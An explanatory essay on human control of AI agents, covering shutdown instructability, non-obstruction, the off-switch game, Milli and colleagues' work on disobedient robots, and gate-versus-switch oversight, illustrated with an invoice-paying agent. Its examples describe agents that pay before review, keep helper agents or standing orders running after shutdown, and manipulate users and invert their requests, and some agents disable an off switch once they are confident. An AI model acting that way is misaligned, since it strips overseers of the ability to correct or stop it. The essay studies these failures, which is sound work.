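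The guarantee concerns only an average, so individual cases can go badly, as the undetected fraud does. It also ensures no more than the neutral level, so an agent that never does anything useful can meet it.

### Requests that never come

The proof above also holds under Carey and Everitt's weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", because it only uses what happens when the human actually asks. If the aim were a non-negative result for this person, with these values and habits, the intervention do(H=0) would be unnecessary.

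The reason to require this ability is that what people want can change. A user might enjoy a chatbot and never want it to stop, even though it would ignore her if she asked. Since she never asks, the chatbot meets the weaker condition, and she gets everything she wants from it. If she has work to finish one evening and asks it to shut down, it will keep talking. It would have done the same on any earlier evening, and setting H to 0 from outside at any time would have shown this.

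On the steering view, she was never in control of the chatbot, even while she was satisfied with it. Someone who cares only about how things turn out could reply that she lost nothing until that evening. The two sides agree on the facts of the example but disagree about whether a power matters when it isn't used.

### Non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt formalize the test. They take the idea from the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, who proposed in 2020 that people want correctable systems because such systems are "non-obstructive", meaning they don't get in a person's way, whatever they turn out to want.

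In the formal version, the policy stays fixed while the person changes. One function, g^U, replaces the human's utility, and another, g^H, replaces the way the human decides whether to ask for shutdown. A user might go from disliking the chatbot to liking it, for example, and stop asking it to shut down. The policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after each of them,

E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}].

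The person would do at least as well with the agent running as by shutting it down, even if they had wanted something else and acted on that wish.

The inequality has to allow ties. An agent that always shuts down can only match the result of shutdown, not exceed it, so a strict inequality would class it as obstructive even though it doesn't obstruct anyone once it is off.

Obedience alone doesn't protect a person through every such change. If a user comes to hate an obedient chatbot but never asks it to stop, it keeps talking and she suffers because she didn't ask. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the person remains vigilant in any circumstances where they were vigilant before. Under that restriction, they prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change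 (Theorem 14). This partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture, made in a comment to Turner, that being correctable might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

One direction of the proof reuses the two groups of situations. An obedient agent stays obedient when the person changes, because do(H=0) overrides whatever function would have produced the request, and the change in utility comes after shutdown in the causal order. (The printed proof ends this step with "= 0", but the definition of obedience gives 1. This error doesn't affect the argument.) The person stays vigilant by assumption. So the person does at least as well as under shutdown.

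Carey and Everitt's appendix proves the other direction, which explains why they require obedience with probability 1. Suppose the agent might not shut down if asked in one particular situation. The proof changes the person so that she asks in that situation and an ignored request leaves her worse off by some amount α. However rare the failure is, a large enough α makes the agent worse for her than shutdown. A similar construction handles a lapse in vigilance by adding a large penalty for the cases in which she should have asked and the agent kept running.

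The result is this strict because the proof allows every possible change, including ones that no actual person would undergo. Under the theorem, an agent that ignores one request in a billion is obstructive, because somebody could in principle care about that request more than about everything else combined. A company that knows roughly what its supervisors might come to want could accept a less strict standard. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of ensuring vigilance with probability 1, and they leave open how close would be safe enough.

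### Speed, and what to compare the agent with

An agent that accepts every correction can still leave its supervisor without control if it finishes the job before she can respond. A definition of control that only rules out resistance and manipulation would wrongly count her as in control.

Non-obstruction can detect this problem, but only if we compare the fast agent with a world in which nobody switched it on. For many of the things the supervisor might have wanted, she would have been better off there, so the agent obstructs her. Carey and Everitt's version instead compares running the agent with shutting it down at S, after the early decision D1 has had its effects. If the agent sent the money before anyone could object, the money is gone in both cases, so they come out equal.

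Carey and Everitt suggest breaking a long interaction into many small shutdown problems. This helps when the damage builds up over several steps, because the supervisor gets a chance to intervene between them, but not when a single step does all the damage.

The comparison with never switching the agent on has two problems. Every agent obstructs a person whose only wish is that nobody ever runs one, so somebody has to decide which wishes to include. And if thieves would have emptied the account tomorrow, an agent that empties it today leaves the company no worse off by the end of the week. A defender can consistently reply that the test measures how much the agent changes the person's prospects, and that it changes nothing if the loss would have happened anyway. But then the test can't be used to decide whether the agent did something wrong.

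Carey and Everitt also criticize their own version of non-obstruction because it doesn't require caution. The agent that has taken over the payroll passes, because losing $2,000 is better than losing $10,000. An agent lowers the standard it has to meet by making shutdown worse. The payroll agent would fail under the other comparison, since the company could have kept its old payroll and lost nothing.

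### Control over outcomes and control over the agent

Obedience and non-obstruction both concern what the person can do about the agent. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people mainly care about being able to do what they want, and that this is what control is first of all about. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably.

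The phrase about foregone conclusions excludes goals that would come about even if the person did nothing. Someone might want the sun to rise tomorrow and reliably get it, but nobody would say they control the sun. The word "reliably" excludes luck, so someone who wins the lottery without cheating doesn't control the outcome.

By this definition, the supervisor does not control the payment through a decision that is idle for it, even if she is delighted with every result. If the outcome is fixed whatever she decides, whether the money leaves or stays, she cannot bring about the other outcome. If the money leaves with probability one half whatever she decides, as with the agent that tosses a coin, she sometimes gets what she wants, but only by chance.

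If she can call the bank and block the transfer, she can still achieve her goal of stopping a payment, whatever the agent does with her instructions. Chin and colleagues stress that people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling an AI system. They also argue that people can lose control even when no AI system gains any, because they have more to deal with than they can handle. A supervisor with a perfectly obedient agent and 5,000 requests a day is in that position. Her stops would all work, but she can't read the invoices fast enough to know which payments to stop. In Carey and Everitt's model, this would count as a failure of vigilance.

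Chin and colleagues deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, which makes their definition easy to apply to a government or a sports team and hard to test on a particular agent. The payment example is simple enough to put a number on the supervisor's power. Suppose she wants a given payment made with probability one half and wants it stopped otherwise, and score 1 each time she gets what she wants. Compare her average score when she acts on her own wishes with her average score when somebody else decides, whose wishes are drawn independently of hers. With p₁ as the probability of payment if she approves and p₀ as the probability if she stops it,

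power = ½(p₁ − p₀).

An obedient agent gives her a power of ½, and an agent that ignores her or tosses a coin gives her 0. An agent that inverts her decisions gives her −½, since she would do better to let a stranger decide. Unlike the degree of influence, this measure distinguishes an agent that obeys her from one that inverts her decisions. Her power in this sense depends partly on what she knows, because it rises to ½ once she discovers the inversion and enters the opposite of what she wants, even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

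The measure shows whether the person's wishes steer the payments, but not where those wishes came from. Suppose an obedient agent has talked her into wanting every payment. She approves them all and scores 1, while a stranger deciding at random would score ½ for her, so her power still comes out at ½.

### Applying the definitions to idle decisions

Suppose an agent is handling a fraudulent invoice for $8,000, and the supervisor tries to stop the agent by asking the system to shut down. In every row of the table, her decision has no effect on whether the money is paid. Carey and Everitt's version includes non-obstruction.

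| What the agent does | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution | Non-obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shuts down and pays nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pays before the review, then shuts down if asked | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Commits the company so that running and shutting down both lead to payment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Has a helper agent that survives the stop and pays | Fail | Pass if she asks | Pass | Fail |
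| Leaves a standing order at the bank, then shuts down if asked | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The agent that always shuts down meets every condition, because none of them rules out doing too little. Thornley's competence requirement would exclude this agent, and so would the power measure, on which the person scores 0.

Paying early passes obedience here because the system does shut down at noon, though it would fail if the condition covered the payment itself. It fails caution because the $8,000 is gone even if the system shuts down, which leaves the company below the neutral level. It satisfies vigilance trivially, since shutting down wouldn't bring the money back and she has no need to ask for a shutdown.

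Caution depends on the average outcome, however. In a variant of the earlier example, the agent pays all 100 invoices, one of which is fraudulent, before the review. Shutting it down at noon leaves the company $19 better off per invoice on average, so the agent is cautious. It is also obedient and leaves the supervisor vigilant, so it is shutdown instructable, even though she has no say over any payment and the fraud goes through.

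Whether each kind of backup violates obedience depends on what counts as shutdown. A helper agent is part of the system, so S = 0 is false while it runs, and the backup violates obedience. A standing order is only an instruction on file at the bank. If the system includes only agents, it has shut down even though the bank still makes the payment. Carey and Everitt say that an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back to the user responsibly, which would cover this case. They also say that researchers have given little attention to defining shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for simple systems, but it may be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and may achieve nothing for one that has passed its work to other agents.

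If the invoice is sound instead of fraudulent, every failure of caution in the table becomes a pass. The agent pays it at nine, as the company wants, and the supervisor's decision at noon still has no effect. This violates none of Carey and Everitt's conditions, which limit how badly a person can fare on average when her decisions don't matter but don't require her decisions to matter.

Someone who thinks the person must be able to steer would have to require more, most obviously that the money leaves with probability 1 when her decision is set to approve and with probability 0 when it is set to stop. That would exclude all the policies in the table, along with harmless early payment. It would also oblige the agent to pay an invoice it has found to be forged if she approves it by mistake. Carey and Everitt don't think human control solves every problem, and they note that designers must sometimes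 limit it because users make harmful requests. A company could require only that her decision to stop prevents payment, and let the agent refuse to pay when she approves, but then her decision is idle again whenever the agent refuses.

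## The view that the right outcome matters more than influence

Out of 100 invoices, the supervisor in the payment example mistakenly approves 2 of the 20 faulty ones and stops 8 of the 80 sound ones. Suppose each sound payment is worth $100 to the company and each faulty one costs it $8,000. If the agent obeys her, it pays 72 sound invoices and 2 faulty ones, and the company loses $8,800. If the agent ignores her and judges every invoice correctly, her decisions are causally idle and the company gains $8,000, which leaves it $16,800 better off than if the agent had obeyed.

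Someone who cares mainly about outcomes would choose the second agent. On this view, her influence is a way to get the right payments made, and it has no value when it makes the payments worse.

### What obedience costs when people err

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalise the argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person and a robot want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. At each step she orders an action, sometimes the wrong one, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. A blindly obedient robot always carries out the order, while the alternative robot treats her orders as evidence about her preferences and does whatever is best by its current estimate of them. Inferring goals from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

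The "autonomy advantage" is how much more reward the robot gets, on average, than it would by carrying out the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order if and only if the person always gives the right one. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are worse evidence.

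In the long run, this robot follows only the orders that name the best action. By then it has learned enough from her earlier orders that one more barely changes its estimate. If somebody replaced her order with a different one, the robot would still do what is best for her, so her later orders are idle.

All this assumes that the robot's model covers everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of it out of their simulations, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant considerations instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same. If it would often have acted differently, its model is probably missing something and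 it should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

### Shutting down without being asked

Human error is only one argument for this view. Carey and Everitt count it as a drawback of shutdown instructability that somebody has to supervise the agent constantly. If a fraudulent invoice arrives while the supervisor is asleep and the agent's only safeguard is obedience, the agent pays it. Some instructions also ought to have no effect, as when a supervisor with a grudge tries to stop a colleague's wages.

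Carey and Everitt therefore define a condition that doesn't mention the human's request at all. A policy π is shutdown aligned if, for every situation pa that the human might face,

E^π[U | pa] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa] implies P^π(S=0 | pa) = 1.

The left-hand condition, that running has a lower expected utility than shutdown, also appears in the definition of vigilance, where it requires the human to ask for shutdown. Here it requires the system to shut down whether or not anyone asks.

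By their Proposition 8, any policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial, meaning E^π[U] ≥ 0. The proof follows the one for shutdown instructability. That proof used obedience and vigilance only to show that the system shuts down in the bad situations, which shutdown alignment assumes directly.

A system that is certain to shut down gives the human the same outcome as a forced shutdown, so it can't be worse than one. The definition therefore reduces to the requirement that the system never be worse than shutdown, on average, in any situation the human can see.

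The agent that ignores the supervisor and pays only sound invoices passes both tests. So does the agent from the earlier example that hides one fraudulent invoice among 99 sound ones. Neither vigilance nor shutdown alignment protects the supervisor from a bad case she can't tell apart from the good ones.

### Why an unsure agent waits

To be shutdown aligned, an agent has to know when shutdown is better. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is one proposal for how it could find out. CIRL treats the person and the machine as partners in a game. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what she does.

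Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U_a to the person, and it doesn't know U_a. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's gain from waiting is

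Δ = E[π^H(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

where π^H(U_a) is the probability that she lets an action of that value go ahead.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot can expect to do at least as well by waiting for her decision as by acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. She stops exactly the actions that would have hurt her, so the robot gains information by waiting and loses nothing. If the stops came at random, as in a power cut, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

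Suppose a payment agent is 90% sure that an invoice is sound. Paying a sound invoice is worth $100 to the company, and paying a bad one costs it $500. Paying at once is therefore worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $40 on average. If the agent waits for a supervisor who never errs, the supervisor will approve the invoice if it is sound and block it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × $100 = $90 on average, which is $50 more than paying at once.

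Now let the supervisor make the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of invoice it is. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × $100 − 0.1 × e × $500 = $90 − $140e,

which beats paying at once only if e is below about 36%. The table repeats the calculation for a more confident agent.

| Agent's confidence that the invoice is sound | Value of paying at once | Value of waiting for a perfect supervisor | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which the agent should not wait |
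|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | $90 | $50 | 36% |
| 99% | $94 | $99 | $5 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | $99.40 | $99.90 | $0.50 | 0.5% |
| 100% | $100 | $100 | $0 | 0% |

### How the reason to wait disappears

Once an agent is 99.9% confident about an invoice, it is no longer worth consulting a supervisor who gets one in a hundred wrong. An agent that is completely certain has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing a person is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

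Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a compact rule for a person who errs more often when less is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β at $50, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when $50 is at stake and 12% of the time when $100 is. If σ is $100, the agent waits as long as the gain or loss it expects is no more than $100. If it learns enough to halve σ, that limit falls to $25. The exact numbers depend on the bell curve and on this pattern of mistakes, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejects as typically unrealistic. Its more general analysis covers any belief and any kind of human error, and the agent's choice still comes down to five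 statistics.

Designers can't simply keep the agent unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but lowers the value it produces, and that value falls faster when the agent has more actions to choose from. The researchers also note that in their game the off switch is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. An agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

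Other agents can also remove the reason to wait for human approval. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyber threats. If the other system is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting at once is worth 4. If both are running and both wait, each gets 6. But if one expects the other to act at once, it gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting. Both systems acting without approval is therefore a stable outcome, even though each would wait if it were the only one running.

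In all these cases the agent correctly understands what it is unsure about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when it doesn't. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the agent values the −50 outcome at +54. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. She therefore gets −50 in 5% of cases, which takes 2.5 off her average. Since she never gets more than 2 in the remaining cases, her average is negative however good her recommendations are.

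An off switch doesn't help her if the agent decides whether to respect it, because the agent evaluates her request with the same faulty formula. If the programmers hard-code the agent to stop on request, she can recommend the safe action and switch off any agent that ignores her. She then gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.9. Hard-coding still fails if the agent can avoid the point at which the switch works.

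The faulty agent doesn't know whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but it is certain that one of those values is right, which is what it should doubt. Milli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this agent, because it assumes the robot draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the designers having got the agent's objective right. This is a serious problem for the outcome view, because it requires trusting the agent's judgement in the cases where a person would most want to overrule it.

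### The agent that garbles a request and then reverses it

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can leave a person in a bad position. In Carey and Everitt's example, the manipulate-and-invert chatbot first confuses its users, so that those who want it to stop say nothing and those who want it to continue ask for shutdown. It then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel, so it shuts down for exactly the users who are better off without it. The average outcome for its users is ½, the same as with a chatbot that obeys them without manipulating them.

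This chatbot is shutdown aligned. Its users' requests aren't idle, because each one determines what happens, even though the result is the opposite of what the user requested. A chatbot that ignored the requests and learned each user's wishes from old messages would get the same results, but its users' requests would be idle.

Carey and Everitt then suppose that the user comes to want simply to be obeyed. Scoring her 1 if the chatbot does what she asks and −1 if it doesn't reproduces their figures. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot never does what she asks, so her expected utility is −1. A forced shutdown would give her what she asked for half the time, for an average of 0. She would be better off with the chatbot switched off, so it is obstructive by the earlier test. This is their Proposition 15, that shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction even when the person stays vigilant.

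By the paper's Proposition 9, every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned. An agent that keeps the person vigilant and obeys her therefore gives her all the protection that alignment does, and it also protects her in more cases where she changes her mind.

Someone who holds the outcome view can answer that a better agent would notice she now wants to be obeyed, and would obey. But the agent would need evidence of this, and the most direct evidence is what she tells it, which this chatbot has garbled. Carey and Everitt give a related example in which a CIRL agent distorts and then decodes a person's report of which of three options she prefers. She gets slightly more than ⅔ on average if the agent is right about how the distortion works, and −⅔ if it is wrong. An agent that leaves her report alone and follows it gets her ⅔ either way.

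### When alignment would require obedience

Carey and Everitt also offer a result that brings the two views closer together. In some circumstances, they argue, an agent can be shutdown aligned only by letting the person give an accurate instruction and then following it. Their Theorem 10 has four conditions:

- The agent doesn't shut down in every case.
- Its decision after the human's request settles whether the system shuts down.
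- It is uncertain about the human's values, so that when the human asks for shutdown, or fails to ask when she should, shutdown might be the better option.
- It is cautious.

A shutdown aligned policy that meets them is "weakly" shutdown instructable, which means it is cautious, keeps the human vigilant and obeys every request she actually makes.

Suppose the supervisor asks the agent to shut down and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that she is right. Alignment requires it to always shut down when shutdown is better, so it has to comply, because carrying on would sometimes leave it running when it shouldn't be. If it has kept her so uninformed that her silence reveals nothing, it has to shut down when she is silent too. To get any work done, the agent must therefore tell her enough for her silence to mean that it can continue.

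The formal condition on uncertainty is stricter than this argument needs. If there is any chance that the person will ask for shutdown, the agent must be unable to rule out that shutdown is better, whatever it observes, including her decision to let it continue. The honest chatbot fails this condition because a user who lets it continue has shown that she values the conversation. The proof implies that a shutdown-aligned agent can meet all four conditions only if the person never asks for shutdown, in which case it obeys her shutdown requests trivially because she makes none. The informal argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for people who sometimes ask for shutdown.

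If the argument fails for a very capable agent, the most likely reason is that the agent isn't uncertain about what the person wants. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot already lacks this uncertainty, since it can infer from a garbled shutdown request that the user wants to continue. An agent that has read years of a company's correspondence might know what the supervisor wants before she decides. Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18 even assumes such knowledge. It shows that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned if it knows the person's values for certain when it makes its last decision, controls its own shutdown, sees everything she sees, and deals with someone who never asks for shutdown when continuing is better. This knowledge supports obedience only if it comes from her request, because the request adds nothing if the agent already knows her values.

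Some uncertainty can remain even after good observation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which every action that suits one goal also suits another. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the supervisor wants an invoice paid and that she doesn't mind either way. She always approves it if she wants it paid, and approves it half the time if she doesn't mind. Even if she is perfectly rational, the agent can be only two-thirds sure after seeing her approve that she wanted it paid. More decisions, or a look at her email, could still resolve the uncertainty.

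A capable agent may also fail the shutdown condition if it has handed work to helpers that keep running after it stops, or the caution condition if the company can no longer do without it. Even when all the conditions hold, the agent only has to obey the requests that this person actually makes, given her present wishes and habits.

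## The view that the person's role in the process counts

So far, the supervisor has had to answer before the agent pays. The company could instead give her an hour to object, after which the agent pays by default. If the agent carries out whatever she decides, her degree of influence is 1 under both arrangements. But if she falls asleep without answering while 30 invoices are waiting, the agent pays none under the first arrangement and all 30 under the second.

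A third view of human control, which starts from this difference, is that we should judge oversight by a person's position in the process that produces a decision, and by whether she has what she needs to use that position.

### Gates and switches

Engineers and lawyers usually describe such positions as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", but they use the phrases inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that "in the loop" can refer to an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels, or to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The system needs the annotator's labels to continue, but the recommendation can take effect without the manager.

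Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" causally. A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process needs her contribution to produce an output that takes effect. They compare her to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces an output when nobody outside it intervenes, but she could intervene to prevent, change or override that output or the process itself. They compare her to a switch.

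The scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale, this step is one more increase in the machine's authority, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the person's causal role in kind, from a gate to a switch. The waiting period that Oktenli proposes for military systems is a gate, since the system aborts unless someone authorises the action. It would be a switch if the system acted automatically after the wait.

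Whether a person is a gate or a switch depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. Similarly, the supervisor may be a gate for one payment order while a standing arrangement pays the same supplier without her. She is in the loop if the process is "sending this order" but not if it is "paying this supplier". A company could therefore truthfully report that it has a human in the loop even though the supplier gets paid without her.

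### When the correction comes

Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a person on the loop can make corrections:

- Synchronous: she watches the payments and can stop one before it takes effect.
- Asynchronous: she reviews the week's payments on Friday and changes how the agent handles later ones.
- Anticipatory: she sets limits before the agent starts, such as no payments above $5,000.

Only synchronous correction lets the reviewer intervene in an individual decision as it happens, though it can involve a long delay. If the company holds all payments until she reviews them on Friday, her correction is synchronous because she can stop a payment before it goes out. An asynchronous reviewer's decision about an invoice is causally idle for that invoice, though it may have a large effect on next month's payments.

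An agent that acts before she reviews can therefore change which kind of overseer she is. If it pays at nine and she reviews at noon, the check that the company set up as synchronous has become asynchronous. She can still usefully correct the agent's future behaviour, but she can't correct that payment.

Baum and Laux count anticipatory correction as human involvement only if the person sets the limits for a particular use of a deployed system and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. These conditions distinguish it from ordinary design, where every choice also limits what the system does later. In their example, a car brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene, but a driver who can adjust the braking sensitivity still has anticipatory influence.

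Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this idea for AI agents. They imagine a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the agent's purpose, and looking for patterns afterwards would be too coarse to protect her commitments to the people she writes to. She gives the agent an agenda of rules, values and conditions for referring a matter to her, and revises it after inspecting the results. She still influences what the agent does, but mostly before it acts.

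Moving the decision earlier doesn't guarantee that it has an effect. Baum and colleagues draw on a test called tracking. A system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A $5,000 limit passes only if a $20,000 limit would have led to different payments when invoices over $5,000 arrived. In a month with only small invoices, an agent that ignores the limit leaves the same records as one that follows it. The proposal is philosophical, and how reliably agents follow such agendas is an empirical question.

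### Watching without stepping in

Most of the time, a person on the loop looks at an output, such as a payment, finds it sound and lets it through. Baum and Laux say that this makes no causal difference to that payment, because it would have gone out without her. But they deny that her watching is idle, because it certifies the output and because she would have stopped a defective one.

The claim that her watching makes no causal difference is based on comparing her silence with her absence. Whether her decision is causally idle depends on a comparison between her options, which here are letting the payment go through and stopping it. Her decision has an effect as long as stopping the payment would keep the money in the account, even if watching in silence has the same result as being absent.

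Her watching protects the company only if she recognises faulty invoices and her vetoes work. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of every 100 invoices are faulty and she would veto 18 of them. Suppose also that she would veto 8 of the 80 sound ones, and that the agent pays every invoice she doesn't veto. If her vetoes always work, 74 payments go out, 2 of them faulty. If they never work, 100 go out, 20 of them faulty. If only 4% of them work, as with the unreliable agent described earlier, the chance of preventing a faulty payment falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.04, or 3.6%.

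Each of the three ways of making a decision idle defeats the veto. The overseer may watch as attentively as before, but a defective payment would no longer be prevented.

Her silence keeps some of its value as certification. Of the 74 invoices she lets through, 72 are sound whether or not her vetoes work, so an auditor who can see her decisions still learns something from them. But someone who sees only that a payment went out, such as a supplier or bank that relies on the company's review process, can no longer infer that she found nothing wrong with it.

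### A gate with nothing to decide

Baum and Laux's definition of a gate requires only that the person's contribution be necessary, not that she be able to choose between different outcomes. A gate therefore isn't necessarily safer than a switch, even though nothing happens without her. Suppose the agent can't pay the $8,000 invoice until the supervisor picks a plan, and both plans pay it by Friday. The supervisor meets the definition of a gate, but her choice between the plans has no effect on whether the agent pays.

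| Arrangement | She chooses H = 1 | She chooses H = 0 | She doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working gate | Paid | Not paid | Not paid |
| Working switch | Paid | Not paid | Paid |
| Gate where both options are payment plans | Paid | Paid | Not paid |
| Switch with a backup that retries until the supplier is paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Payment before the review | Paid | Paid | Paid |

The last column shows that when she is a gate with equalised options, her only power is to refuse to pick either plan. If she is free to do that, silence is a third option and her decision is not idle. This power is crude because using it also holds up payments she wants made, and she may lose her job if answering is part of her duties. The company can remove it by adding a deadline after which the agent picks a plan itself, which would also mean she is no longer a gate. It can also pass unanswered requests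 to a colleague, in which case someone's answer would still be necessary, but it would not have to be hers.

A backup that responds only to an explicit stop produces the same pattern as the two payment plans. The money goes out whether she approves or objects, but stays if she says nothing. Here too she is a necessary part of the process, so a reviewer who checked only whether it could run without her would find nothing wrong.

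### Causal power and the ability to use it

The definition of a switch is also easy to meet, because it requires only that some possible intervention by the person would prevent, change or override the output. A supervisor whose stops work 4% of the time qualifies, and so does one who can change only the payment date. Baum and Laux intend the definitions to describe causal structure, and they add a stricter one for oversight. Under it, a human overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates.

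From this, Baum and Laux conclude that an overseer is always on the loop. Being in the loop isn't enough to make someone an overseer, since a person may have to click "approve" on every decision and never read any of them. It's less clear why someone whose approval is required can't also be an overseer. A supervisor who studies each invoice before approving it seems to be prepared, to monitor and to reduce risk. Baum and Laux would say that she has two roles, one in the process and one overseeing it, and that combining them creates conflicts of interest. Those conflicts are real, but the claim that oversight always belongs to the second role comes from how they use the word "oversight" and doesn't follow from the definition of an overseer alone.

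The requirement that the person be able to change something has its own name in an earlier account. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all of the following:

- causal power, meaning the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world
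- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation she is deciding about
- self-control, so that she can choose any available course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which here means that she wants to reduce the risk.

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which only seem to let a person influence the system. Their examples include a broken stop button, a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default, and an override that is available for only a split second. None of these involves an agent that defeats the override, but the condition applies whatever the cause. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. By that standard, refusing to pick a payment plan is a real option.

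The phrase "relevant aspect" helps determine how finely to describe the outcome. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, so the outcome that matters is the one that carries the risk. How much power is "sufficient" depends on the setting. A robot working beside people in a factory might need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, the power to disregard its ranking and report problems to the provider may be enough. Sterz and colleagues leave the term vague on purpose and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so their definition doesn't settle whether stops that work 90% of the time are good enough.

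Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split the ability to intervene into two preconditions. The first concerns the person, including her authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation. The second is that an intervention is available and would address the risk at hand. A backup removes the second precondition without affecting the first, so training the supervisor or giving her more authority wouldn't help. Gaube and colleagues also recommend separate layers of oversight, with some people checking individual outputs as they appear and others looking for patterns across many. Someone in the second group could compare the supervisor's stops with the company's bank statements, and might find a backup that the supervisor can't see from her own screen.

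The same paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If the agent makes no mistakes, this measure gives a different result from a test of causal power. A person with a working veto over such an agent has full causal power but prevents no harm. Anyone who values the person's position in the process for itself would have to say that the veto is worth keeping in case the agent errs, which is close to the steering view's reason for wanting obedience.

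Causal power also affects who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so a supervisor whose decisions have no effect on whether a fraudulent payment goes through isn't responsible for preventing it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

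People may notice when they have nothing to decide. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice did. But feeling involved is poor evidence of causal power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links an overseer's causal power to her sense that her contribution is meaningful. A supervisor facing a hidden backup could have that sense every day, because her approvals precede payments and the agent visibly withdraws each order she stops.

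### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that only pays a company's invoices probably isn't one of them, but the wording shows how a legislator has described an overseer's powers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

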